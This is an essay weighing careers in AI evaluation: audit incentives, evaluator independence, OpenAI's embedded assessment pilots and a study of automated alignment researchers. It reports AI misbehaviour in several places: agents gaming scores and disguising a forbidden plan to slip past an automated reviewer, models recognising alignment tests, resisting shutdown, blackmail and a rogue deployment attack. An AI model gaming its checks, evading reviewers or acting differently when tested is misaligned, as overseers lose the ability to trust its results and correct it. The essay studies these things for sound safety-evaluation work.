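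Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing "can be actively harmful". They think internal audits easily turn into safety-washing, and that standards written by the industry undermine other people's efforts to write better ones. They still prefer external audits to internal ones, as long as the auditors have credible standards to apply.

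These are mostly arguments about incentives. They would be more convincing with a clear case in which a company escaped liability, or defeated a bill, by pointing to its test results. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may show how much weight a court gives to a developer's testing, but it is only a few weeks old. Publishing evaluations can also weaken a company's legal position, because a warning it ignored becomes evidence against it.

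### When developers aim at the test

A measure often stops being a good one once people start optimising for it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* (2026), David Manheim, now head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, lists training to the test among the field's common failures. Apollo Research had the same worry about audits in 2023.

The best evidence comes from Apollo's own work with OpenAI on covert actions. Training seemed to help much more in the main tests than in conversations resembling ordinary use, so anyone who saw only the main results would probably have been too optimistic. OpenAI published both sets of results, so in this case the tests didn't give false reassurance to anyone who read the whole report.

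Another worry is that developers will use evaluations to make their models more capable. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, describes benchmarks as shaping the direction of AI development. In *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, the campaigner Holly Elmore sees no safety benefit in evaluation work at this point, because no scientific result will replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replies that experts also need evaluations to understand what is happening. The same discussion includes the complaint that someone who builds evaluations seemed to be just giving them to the companies that advance AI.

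Evaluation could plausibly help AI companies advance, because a good capability evaluation is a set of difficult, automatically scored tasks, which developers also need for training. Developers can also use a detailed report on where an agent got stuck to decide what to improve. But the leading companies can build such tasks themselves, so an outsider's test probably adds little unless it covers something they had neglected. Evaluators can also limit the help they give by keeping tests private. A private AISI range, for example, is less useful for training than a public benchmark with answers.

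It is harder to avoid helping the companies commercially. In its 2023 theory of change, Apollo counted it as a benefit that auditing "derisks investments" and could bring more of them. It also hoped that audits would increase public trust and prevent accidents like those that damaged confidence in nuclear power. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should count much of this as a drawback, even when the test is accurate and the developer fixes every flaw, because a safer product is usually easier to sell.

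Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It may be small for a single evaluator, since investors have many other reasons to fund AI. Some evaluations also have the opposite effect. Apollo argued that requiring audits would signal to the public that AI is potentially dangerous, and the best-known results of 2026 were mostly alarming. The Zero Energy test and GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, for example, are unlikely to reassure people who read about them.

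### How evaluators can limit the harm, and how to recognise it

Evaluators can make their results harder to misuse by publishing the weaknesses of their tests. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment evaluations as tests, which gave readers a reason to distrust good results from Apollo's own evaluations. Ren and colleagues want creators of safety benchmarks to report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with capability. Wang and colleagues want each safety score to be published with an explanation of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. Evaluators can also check what score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem with R-Judge.

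Feffer and colleagues list questions for red-teamers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the testers should specify the model version, the threat and the level of risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should record what the exercise cost, what the developer will fix and who is responsible for the fix. Bogen warns that such exercises can still become box-ticking, so the answers have to be specific enough for someone to act on.

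To find out later whether an evaluation gave false reassurance, people need to know exactly what the evaluators claimed to rule out. Another team can check a claim that a model can't exploit a certain kind of software flaw by retesting the same model, whereas "no serious concerns" is too vague to prove wrong. Project Naptime retested GPT-4 Turbo and showed that anyone who had relied on the model's original low score was wrong about what attackers could do with it.

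The harm from a mistaken evaluation depends partly on how much a company relies on it. Suppose testers later got expert-level help with a new biological weapon from the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, using methods that were available when Anthropic assessed it. Anthropic's assessment would have been wrong, but the company had kept its safeguards, so the mistake would have done less damage than if it had removed them because of the test.

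The Hugging Face attack was a borderline case of false reassurance. METR had recently judged that agents could plausibly start only a small rogue deployment, so some readers of its report may not have expected such a large attack. But METR had also warned that later agents would be capable of more. The case would have been clear if METR had said that agents couldn't coordinate in this way and OpenAI had relaxed its monitoring as a result.

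## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Outside evaluators can reach their own conclusions, as they have shown by repeatedly publishing findings that embarrassed AI companies. But they have much less freedom to choose what they examine, because a developer controls access to its unreleased models, records and staff. The developer also usually has a say in how much of the evidence evaluators can publish.

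### Access, time and permission to publish

METR's record shows how much outside testing depends on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. If METR fell out with OpenAI or Anthropic, it could still test their public products as a customer. But it would lose access to the unreleased models, unedited reasoning and internal records that it used for its reports on rogue deployments and on AI research at Anthropic.

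Good access is less useful when evaluators have little time to use it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. But according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. Both accounts may be accurate. AISI had four days with the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough to run a cyber range it had already built. If the model had done something unexpected, AISI would have had little chance to build a new test before the launch.

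Contracts also limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside testers, who had to get written approval before publishing anything. The agreements treated unreleased models, their outputs and the agreement's own terms as confidential, so a tester who found the terms too restrictive normally couldn't tell the public what they were. One extract lifted most confidentiality duties after two years, but by then a finding about a frontier model is mostly of historical interest. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it had approved.

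METR has obtained better terms for some of its work. For its report on rogue deployments, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They stated at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers can't check such a statement, but they at least learn from it whether the missing evidence matters.

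When LessWrong carried *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a commenter objected to calling the report independent. OpenAI could redact it and, if it disliked the findings, could refuse the investigators future access or stop giving them free tokens. A statement about redactions addresses only the first problem, because an evaluator worried about losing access may soften a report before the company sees it. This report doesn't look softened, since it exposed embarrassing mistakes in OpenAI's own test, but outsiders can't know which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

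AISI is in a stronger position in one respect, because the British government pays for it. It counts freedom from conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test, among the main benefits of independent evaluation. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks even though the finding clashed with OpenAI's account of the model. But AISI still needs a developer's help to test a model before release or with the safeguards switched off.

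Developers can also learn too much about the tests. If an evaluator runs private tests on a developer's computers, the developer might see the questions and later train a model on them, perhaps by accident. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers each need privacy from the other. It explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides' secrets. The problem is harder for embedded evaluators, who may have to use the developer's equipment.

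### Who pays, and who might hire you next

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. But it chooses whom to invite next time, so an evaluator that relies on repeat business still has a reason to please the company.

METR refuses payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it accepts access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This makes METR less dependent on the companies than a large payment would, but losing the tokens would still affect its work.

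Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, as evaluators in established industries do, but won't accept payment that depends on the outcome. Outside the contract for the work, it refuses grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees don't take part in evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

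Relying on donors has its own drawbacks. In December 2024, Apollo Research was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders spent much of their time fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026, Apollo left its non-profit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). The company raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. It now markets a tool called Watcher. Philanthropists still fund some of its research and governance work.

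The product creates a conflict of interest that Apollo's published norms don't mention. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, and it may also evaluate some of those companies' models. A harsh report could then lose Apollo a software sale as well as an evaluation contract. Apollo also has an incentive to report alarming findings about deceptive agents, because they help sell a tool for monitoring them. Neither incentive proves that Apollo's findings are biased, and its work on scheming began long before it had a product to sell.

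To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time of the change, so Kokotajlo could object to a bad decision but couldn't block it if the other two directors supported it.

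Past and future jobs can influence evaluators too. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may not want to annoy it, and those who used to work for one may still own its shares, which Apollo's rule on financial interests covers. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which are meant to keep people from moving straight between the two sides. Stopping all such movement would be a mistake, because people who have worked at a developer know where problems are likely to be, and former evaluators inside a company know what outsiders need to see.

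### From employee-level access to a pilot

Apollo Research and others wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. This embedded evaluation was supposed to solve much of the access problem, because an outsider who tests only a finished model can't see what went wrong in training or internal use.

After the Hugging Face attack, the companies seemed to agree. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies called in September for "pacing the frontier", or controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

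That was a big promise, because employees can read internal messages, ask a colleague why a test was dropped, and follow up a rumour the same afternoon. Evaluators who could do this might find problems that nobody had thought to list in a contract.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four priority areas and seven principles that OpenAI published later that month. One principle gives the developer time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding such as that training had rewarded a model for deceiving people, because attackers would gain much less from it.

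Apollo welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions about AI development.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

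The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

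Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Someone whose job is to talk to evaluators could tell them something confidential without permission. But even if OpenAI's account is completely right, the firings may affect evaluators, because the next person in Korbak's position has a strong reason to check with a lawyer before answering their questions. OpenAI also lost people who understood outside evaluation well. Korbak worked at AISI and Balesni at Apollo when they led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

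### What the evaluators got

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms in detail. Apollo did so in its announcement and in posts quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

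| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? |
| People | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has reviewed and approved |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
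| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | One report, with Transluce in editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Disclosing limits | Can explain its working conditions, the effect of redactions and the questions it couldn't assess | Will say which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

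METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test the company's monitoring again.

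Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but if it might be for sale one day, it has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

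The right to disclose limits improves on the contracts OpenAI published a year earlier, in which the terms themselves were confidential. Transluce will also document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators' terms. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the unredacted findings.

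Under other terms, Apollo can do much less than an employee can. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that the company refused and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR also reports that if anyone outside OpenAI's list of approved employees approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee from sharing bad news about a manager's decision.

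Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also has good reason to protect trade secrets from people who work with its competitors, as METR and Apollo do.

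These are reasonable grounds for starting cautiously, but OpenAI must have known most of them when Altman made the promise. According to Mowshowitz, the company didn't mention Altman's pledge and presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which may well be true. Mowshowitz was still glad about the pilots, because nobody had forced OpenAI to start them.

By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale feared that it might be unable to reach a definitive result.

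They are right to worry about a clean result in particular. One claim Apollo is assessing is that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could disprove that with a single example, even with narrow access, but it can't rule out an attempt in records it doesn't see. The pilot can therefore produce convincing evidence of problems at OpenAI, but not of their absence. As long as Apollo states this limit plainly in its reports, the narrow access will waste some of its researchers' time but won't mislead the public.

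### What this means for someone choosing an employer

How much an evaluator's dependence on the developer matters varies with the work. Someone who builds cyber ranges mostly needs the model, enough time, a large budget and a version without safeguards, and it is fairly obvious when one of these is missing. Someone who wants to know whether training taught a model to deceive its developers needs old records and frank conversations, and may not know which ones to ask for. A developer can therefore prevent such a finding without refusing any requests. People who want to work on scheming should examine an employer's access terms much more closely than people who want to test hacking.

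Publication is most at risk when a finding concerns an unreleased model, relies on what an employee said, or could drive away a client the evaluator depends on. For example, if Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception by an internal-only model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. That might be enough for an evaluator who mainly wants companies to fix problems, but it would be very frustrating for one who wants to inform voters and lawmakers.

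A redacted report can still be useful. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of AI research at the company, but the report still led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR. Readers had to take more of it on trust, so METR's reputation for independence probably mattered more than if everyone could have checked the evidence.

Independence can make it less likely that a company acts on a finding. Goodfire's researchers will work with the people who train OpenAI's models and can suggest a change directly. An outsider with no ties to a company can publish whatever they like about its released models, but the company can ignore what they publish. In-house evaluators have the best access, but their employer can fire them.

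Before accepting a job, an applicant could ask how much of the organisation's income comes from companies it tests, who can stop it from publishing a report, and what it last published that a developer disliked. Applicants to Apollo could also ask whether its product team sells to the companies its research team evaluates. I would worry more about an evaluator that works for free under secret terms than about one that takes a developer's money but can describe its restrictions in public.

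Evaluators can also be more independent if they can afford to refuse a bad contract. A developer that wants an outside evaluator named in its safety report can go to another organisation if the first refuses, so a single evaluator has limited bargaining power. Shared minimum conditions such as AEF-1 could give evaluators more, but only if the good ones are willing to lose work over them.

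## Does evaluation take people from more valuable work?

Evaluation probably takes some people who would have done more good elsewhere, mainly experienced researchers who could have led alignment projects. It is much less likely to deprive alignment or policy of beginners, because far more of them want to enter the field than it can employ. The comparison between evaluation and alignment research is also changing, since AI agents can now do some kinds of alignment research cheaply once someone has built a good test.

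### Why people end up in evaluation

An evaluator usually has something to show for a few months' work, such as a score, a transcript of a model misbehaving or a flaw that a company then fixed. Employers can judge applicants by asking them to build a test, and good software engineers can learn to do that fairly quickly. Someone trying to work out how to make a superhuman AI system pursue the right goals may have nothing to show after two years. If people choose between the two on these grounds, evaluation will attract enough people while the harder problem stays understaffed, even if everyone agrees that the harder problem matters more.

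The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* praised the evaluation project that later became METR but classed it as governance, because the project would buy time without trying to solve the technical alignment problem directly.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader version of the argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He thinks most people in AI safety work on easy problems rather than those humanity's survival is likely to depend on. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

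Wentworth explains how this happens with imaginary beginners. Alice spends a few months working on how to find out what an AI system knows, even when its answers are misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their answers. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob produces something, but not whether it makes anyone safer, so over time the field fills with people like Bob.

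Carol works on the same problem as Alice but gives up sooner. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. She sees no way to start, so within seconds she turns back to something easier. Later she justifies this, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard part.

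Evaluation fits the description in Wentworth's post well, though the post isn't specifically about evaluation. Wentworth acknowledges assuming that most of the field is streetlighting, and leaves the arguments for that to other posts. Other alignment researchers disagree, and some count METR's work among the research that helps with the central problem.

Even if Wentworth is right, most evaluators needn't feel guilty. He thinks that making any progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. In his view, the student clubs that supply many of the field's recruits mostly attract people below that level, and a short training course can't make up for years of technical study. If so, the loss comes only from the few evaluators who could have made progress on those problems.

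Alfour is more worried about policy work, and accuses evaluators of diverting effort from regulation. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* describes evaluation as the main choice for people who want to combine technical work with policy, and suggests ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as alternatives. Alfour believes most policymakers haven't heard of the risk of extinction. If so, they need someone to explain it more than they need another test result.

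But ControlAI uses test results too. Alfour says it now tends to cite Palisade Research's report on models that resist shutdown and Anthropic's results on models that resort to blackmail. Both are propensity evaluations. So Alfour mostly objects to what METR, Apollo Research and AISI choose to do, and to how close they are to the companies, rather than to testing itself. Similarly, one commenter on the essay thought METR's and Apollo's funding would have been better spent on Palisade or a group like it. Another couldn't see how evaluation takes anything away from new laws, since tests only have much effect when rules or other incentives back them up.

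### Tests and alignment methods need each other

The usual reply to the displacement argument is that alignment researchers need tests to tell whether their methods work. OpenAI and Apollo Research, for example, needed evaluations to measure how much their training had reduced covert actions.

Successful alignment research also makes evaluation more useful, because a finding matters more when developers know how to fix the problem. If a test reveals that a model deceives its users and nobody knows how to train the deception away, the developer can only delay the model's release, monitor it more closely or release it anyway.

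The value of one more evaluator depends on how many people already work on evaluation and on alignment research. Evaluators are needed when the field has plenty of methods but no way to compare them. If there are already plenty of alarming findings and no remedies, the field needs alignment researchers.

The reply is weakest for the problem Carol couldn't solve. If a model can hide problems during tests, another ordinary test won't reveal whether an alignment method worked. Evaluation awareness is an early version of this difficulty. Tests and alignment methods therefore support each other best on problems where people can trust the measurements, and Wentworth would say those are the easier problems.

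### How many people do each kind of work?

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Adding up the organisations in some of the categories gives these totals:

| Kind of work | Estimated full-time staff in 2025 |
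|---|---|
| Evaluation (AISI 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19) | 100 |
| Interpretability | about 120 |
| Theory, including the mathematics of how rational agents behave | about 12 |
| Governance, including government bodies | about 220 |
| Advocacy | about 80 |

On these figures, evaluation organisations employed about a sixth of the technical staff and a tenth of the whole field. That is a lot for three organisations founded in 2023, but it hardly suggests that evaluation dominates the field. The third row could give Wentworth more support, since it shows only a dozen people working on theory. That is very few, even if theory isn't the only way to work on the hardest problems, as Wentworth acknowledges.

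McAleese counts 10 staff at ControlAI, so just ten evaluators who took Alfour's advice could have doubled its staff. But half of the evaluators in the table worked for AISI. If the British government closed AISI, it wouldn't give the money to a group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Some of AISI's staff might join such a group, though people who are good at building cyber ranges may not be good at lobbying.

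McAleese's earlier count, for 2022, was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Non-technical work therefore seems to have grown faster than technical work as the main evaluation organisations appeared. If evaluation were leaving policy short of people, we would expect the opposite. The comparison is rough because the later count includes more organisations. Policy might also have grown even faster without evaluation.

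These numbers are weak. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher. Someone else thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese estimated 30. The categories are also crude. All 40 technical safety staff listed for Anthropic are counted under interpretability, as is Transluce, which now assesses OpenAI's alignment tests. The evaluation total excludes everyone who tests models inside a developer or at a commercial firm like Irregular, so the real number of evaluators is certainly higher.

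The count is also more than a year old. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people at most, but the estimate doesn't count evaluators separately.

### Who is easy to replace?

Most junior researchers now enter AI safety through fellowships, which pay or support them to do a research project under a mentor. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 people may complete one in 2026, about four times the number of technical jobs that McAleese counted in 2025. When Apollo Research first recruited, in 2023, it had many more applicants who met a reasonable standard than it could hire.

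These figures somewhat exaggerate the competition. The same person can apply to ten fellowships, which lowers the acceptance rate of all ten, and someone who completes two may be counted twice in the total. Some fellows never meant to stay in the field. The acceptance rates also come from unpublished research, so outsiders can't check them. Still, it's probably true that many people are competing to enter the field.

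Employers have much more trouble finding experienced people, such as senior researchers who can supervise others, research managers, security specialists, people who understand both the technology and policy, and senior operations staff. Some programmes for beginners leave places empty. Policy organisations publish very little about whom they need, so the evidence is most limited for them.

The concern that evaluation takes people from more valuable work applies mainly to senior people. A new graduate who takes a job at METR probably leaves no gap in alignment research, where hundreds of others want the same entry-level jobs. An experienced researcher who joins METR might otherwise have supervised several of those graduates, who now can't find a mentor. Some evaluators would otherwise have gone to ordinary technology companies or to teams that make AI more capable, so hiring them took no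 one away from safety work.

The best applicant can be hard to replace even when many people apply, depending on how their abilities vary. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which very high scores quickly become rare, the expected gap between the best applicant and the runner-up is the same whether 20 people apply or 2,000. If a few people are vastly better than everyone else, the gap grows as more people apply, so whoever is actually best in a huge field may be very hard to replace.

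Both results assume that the employer can identify the best applicant. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and even good hiring methods predict performance only moderately well, so the person hired may have beaten several equally good candidates by luck. Nobody has measured how ability varies among evaluators, so applicants can learn more from specific evidence about their own situation, such as an employer that has failed to fill the same job for six months.

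### One person, two jobs

A worked example shows how much the choice can depend on the replacement and on whether anyone acts on the results. Dana is an experienced machine learning researcher with two offers, one from an evaluator and one from an alignment team. All the figures are invented. They use the account of value from the first section:

```
(chance of finding something × chance that someone acts × harm avoided)
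    + indirect benefits − harm done

EVALUATION JOB
with Dana:          0.5 × 0.4 × 100 + 6 − 2 = 24
with the runner-up: 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 + 4 − 2 = 14
Dana's impact:      24 − 14 = 10

ALIGNMENT JOB
with Dana:          0.10 × 0.3 × 500 + 3 − 1 = 17
with the runner-up: 0.06 × 0.3 × 500 + 3 − 1 = 11
Dana's impact:      17 − 11 = 6
```

In the alignment job, "finding something" means developing a method that works. That is less likely than finding a flaw, but a method that works prevents more harm. With these figures, Dana should become an evaluator. Small changes reverse the answer:

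| What changes | Dana's impact in evaluation | Dana's impact in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 |
| The evaluation runner-up is nearly as good (0.45 instead of 0.3, with 5 points of indirect benefits) | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody acts on the evaluator's findings | 2 | 6 |
| Dana's alignment work has a 15% chance of success instead of 10% | 10 | 13.5 |

The evaluation job is worth 24 points with Dana in it, compared with 17 for the alignment job. But if the runner-up for the evaluation job is nearly as good, Dana adds little by taking it. People who ask only which kind of work matters most will miss this.

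When nobody acts on the findings, all that remains is the indirect benefits and the harm. With the original runner-up, the two jobs are equally good for Dana if companies act on 20% of what evaluators find:

```
Dana's impact in evaluation = (0.5 − 0.3) × 100 × a + (6 − 4) = 20a + 2
20a + 2 = 6   when   a = 0.2
```

Here a is the chance that someone acts on a finding. For flaws in safeguards, a seems well above 20%, since OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly fixed flaws that government red-teamers reported. For findings that would justify cancelling a release, it may well be below 20%. So Dana should ask what kind of finding the evaluator hopes to produce.

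The last row is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can tell a 10% chance of a research breakthrough from a 15% one. The example shows which questions to ask, but it can't settle the choice for a real person. It also leaves out what the two runners-up do next. Whichever job Dana takes, the runner-up for that job will do something else, so the omission affects the comparison only if one runner-up is more likely than the other to find other useful work.

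### When AI agents do the alignment research

The example assumes that Dana's competitors are human. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could find ways to train a particular kind of bad behaviour out of a model, which is one part of alignment research. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

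They chose ten failures that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, a few agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, trained a small open model for about half an hour and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but they weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

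The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training had closed:

```
gap closed = (score after training − original score)
             / (perfect score − original score)
```

Each failure had three to five benchmarks on which the agents tried to improve the model's results. Chen and colleagues combined these results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. This stopped agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. Methods also failed if they clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

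The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

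Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't fair. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates the result because some attempts score well by luck. The strongest alignment researchers may not have taken part. But agents can try 150 ideas cheaply and a person can't, which matters a lot to an employer deciding how to spend money.

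The agents have also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only those ten failures, so a similar score doesn't mean the two versions were equally safe.

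If agents keep improving, they could change Dana's choice completely. If the alignment job consists of finding training methods for failures that people can already measure, the runner-up might be a team of agents, and Dana's impact could be close to zero. The case for Wentworth's advice also becomes stronger, because people have less reason to spend their careers searching under the streetlight when agents can do it for $4 an hour.

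### The people who build the measures

The agents could work only because people had already chosen, built and checked the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues write that for a failure nobody can measure, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning no score to improve. They suggest dividing the work so that people build the measures, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

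The quality of the measures mattered a great deal. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, but it did when they had several benchmarks that tested for the same failure in different ways. For harmful requests, a method had to work against one benchmark that added a string of text designed to confuse the model, another that asked it to play a character, and a third that reworded the request.

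A good set of tests could therefore be much more useful now. A benchmark for deception used to help only the few research teams with time to use it, but agents can now use it to test hundreds of methods in a couple of days. In Dana's example, this increases the evaluation job's indirect benefits, which no longer depend on a company reading a report and deciding to act.

Bad tests also do more damage, because agents will find their weaknesses faster than people would. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

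Somebody also has to keep producing tests that the agents haven't used. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, so it could no longer serve as an independent check on those methods. They used the simulated conversations as the independent check instead.

The most useful measures will probably be the hardest to build. Some failures are too rare for anyone to have studied them, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The agents in the study could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. If every test took a week, they would learn very slowly. A researcher who found a short test that reliably predicted a failure in week-long tasks would make that failure much easier to fix.

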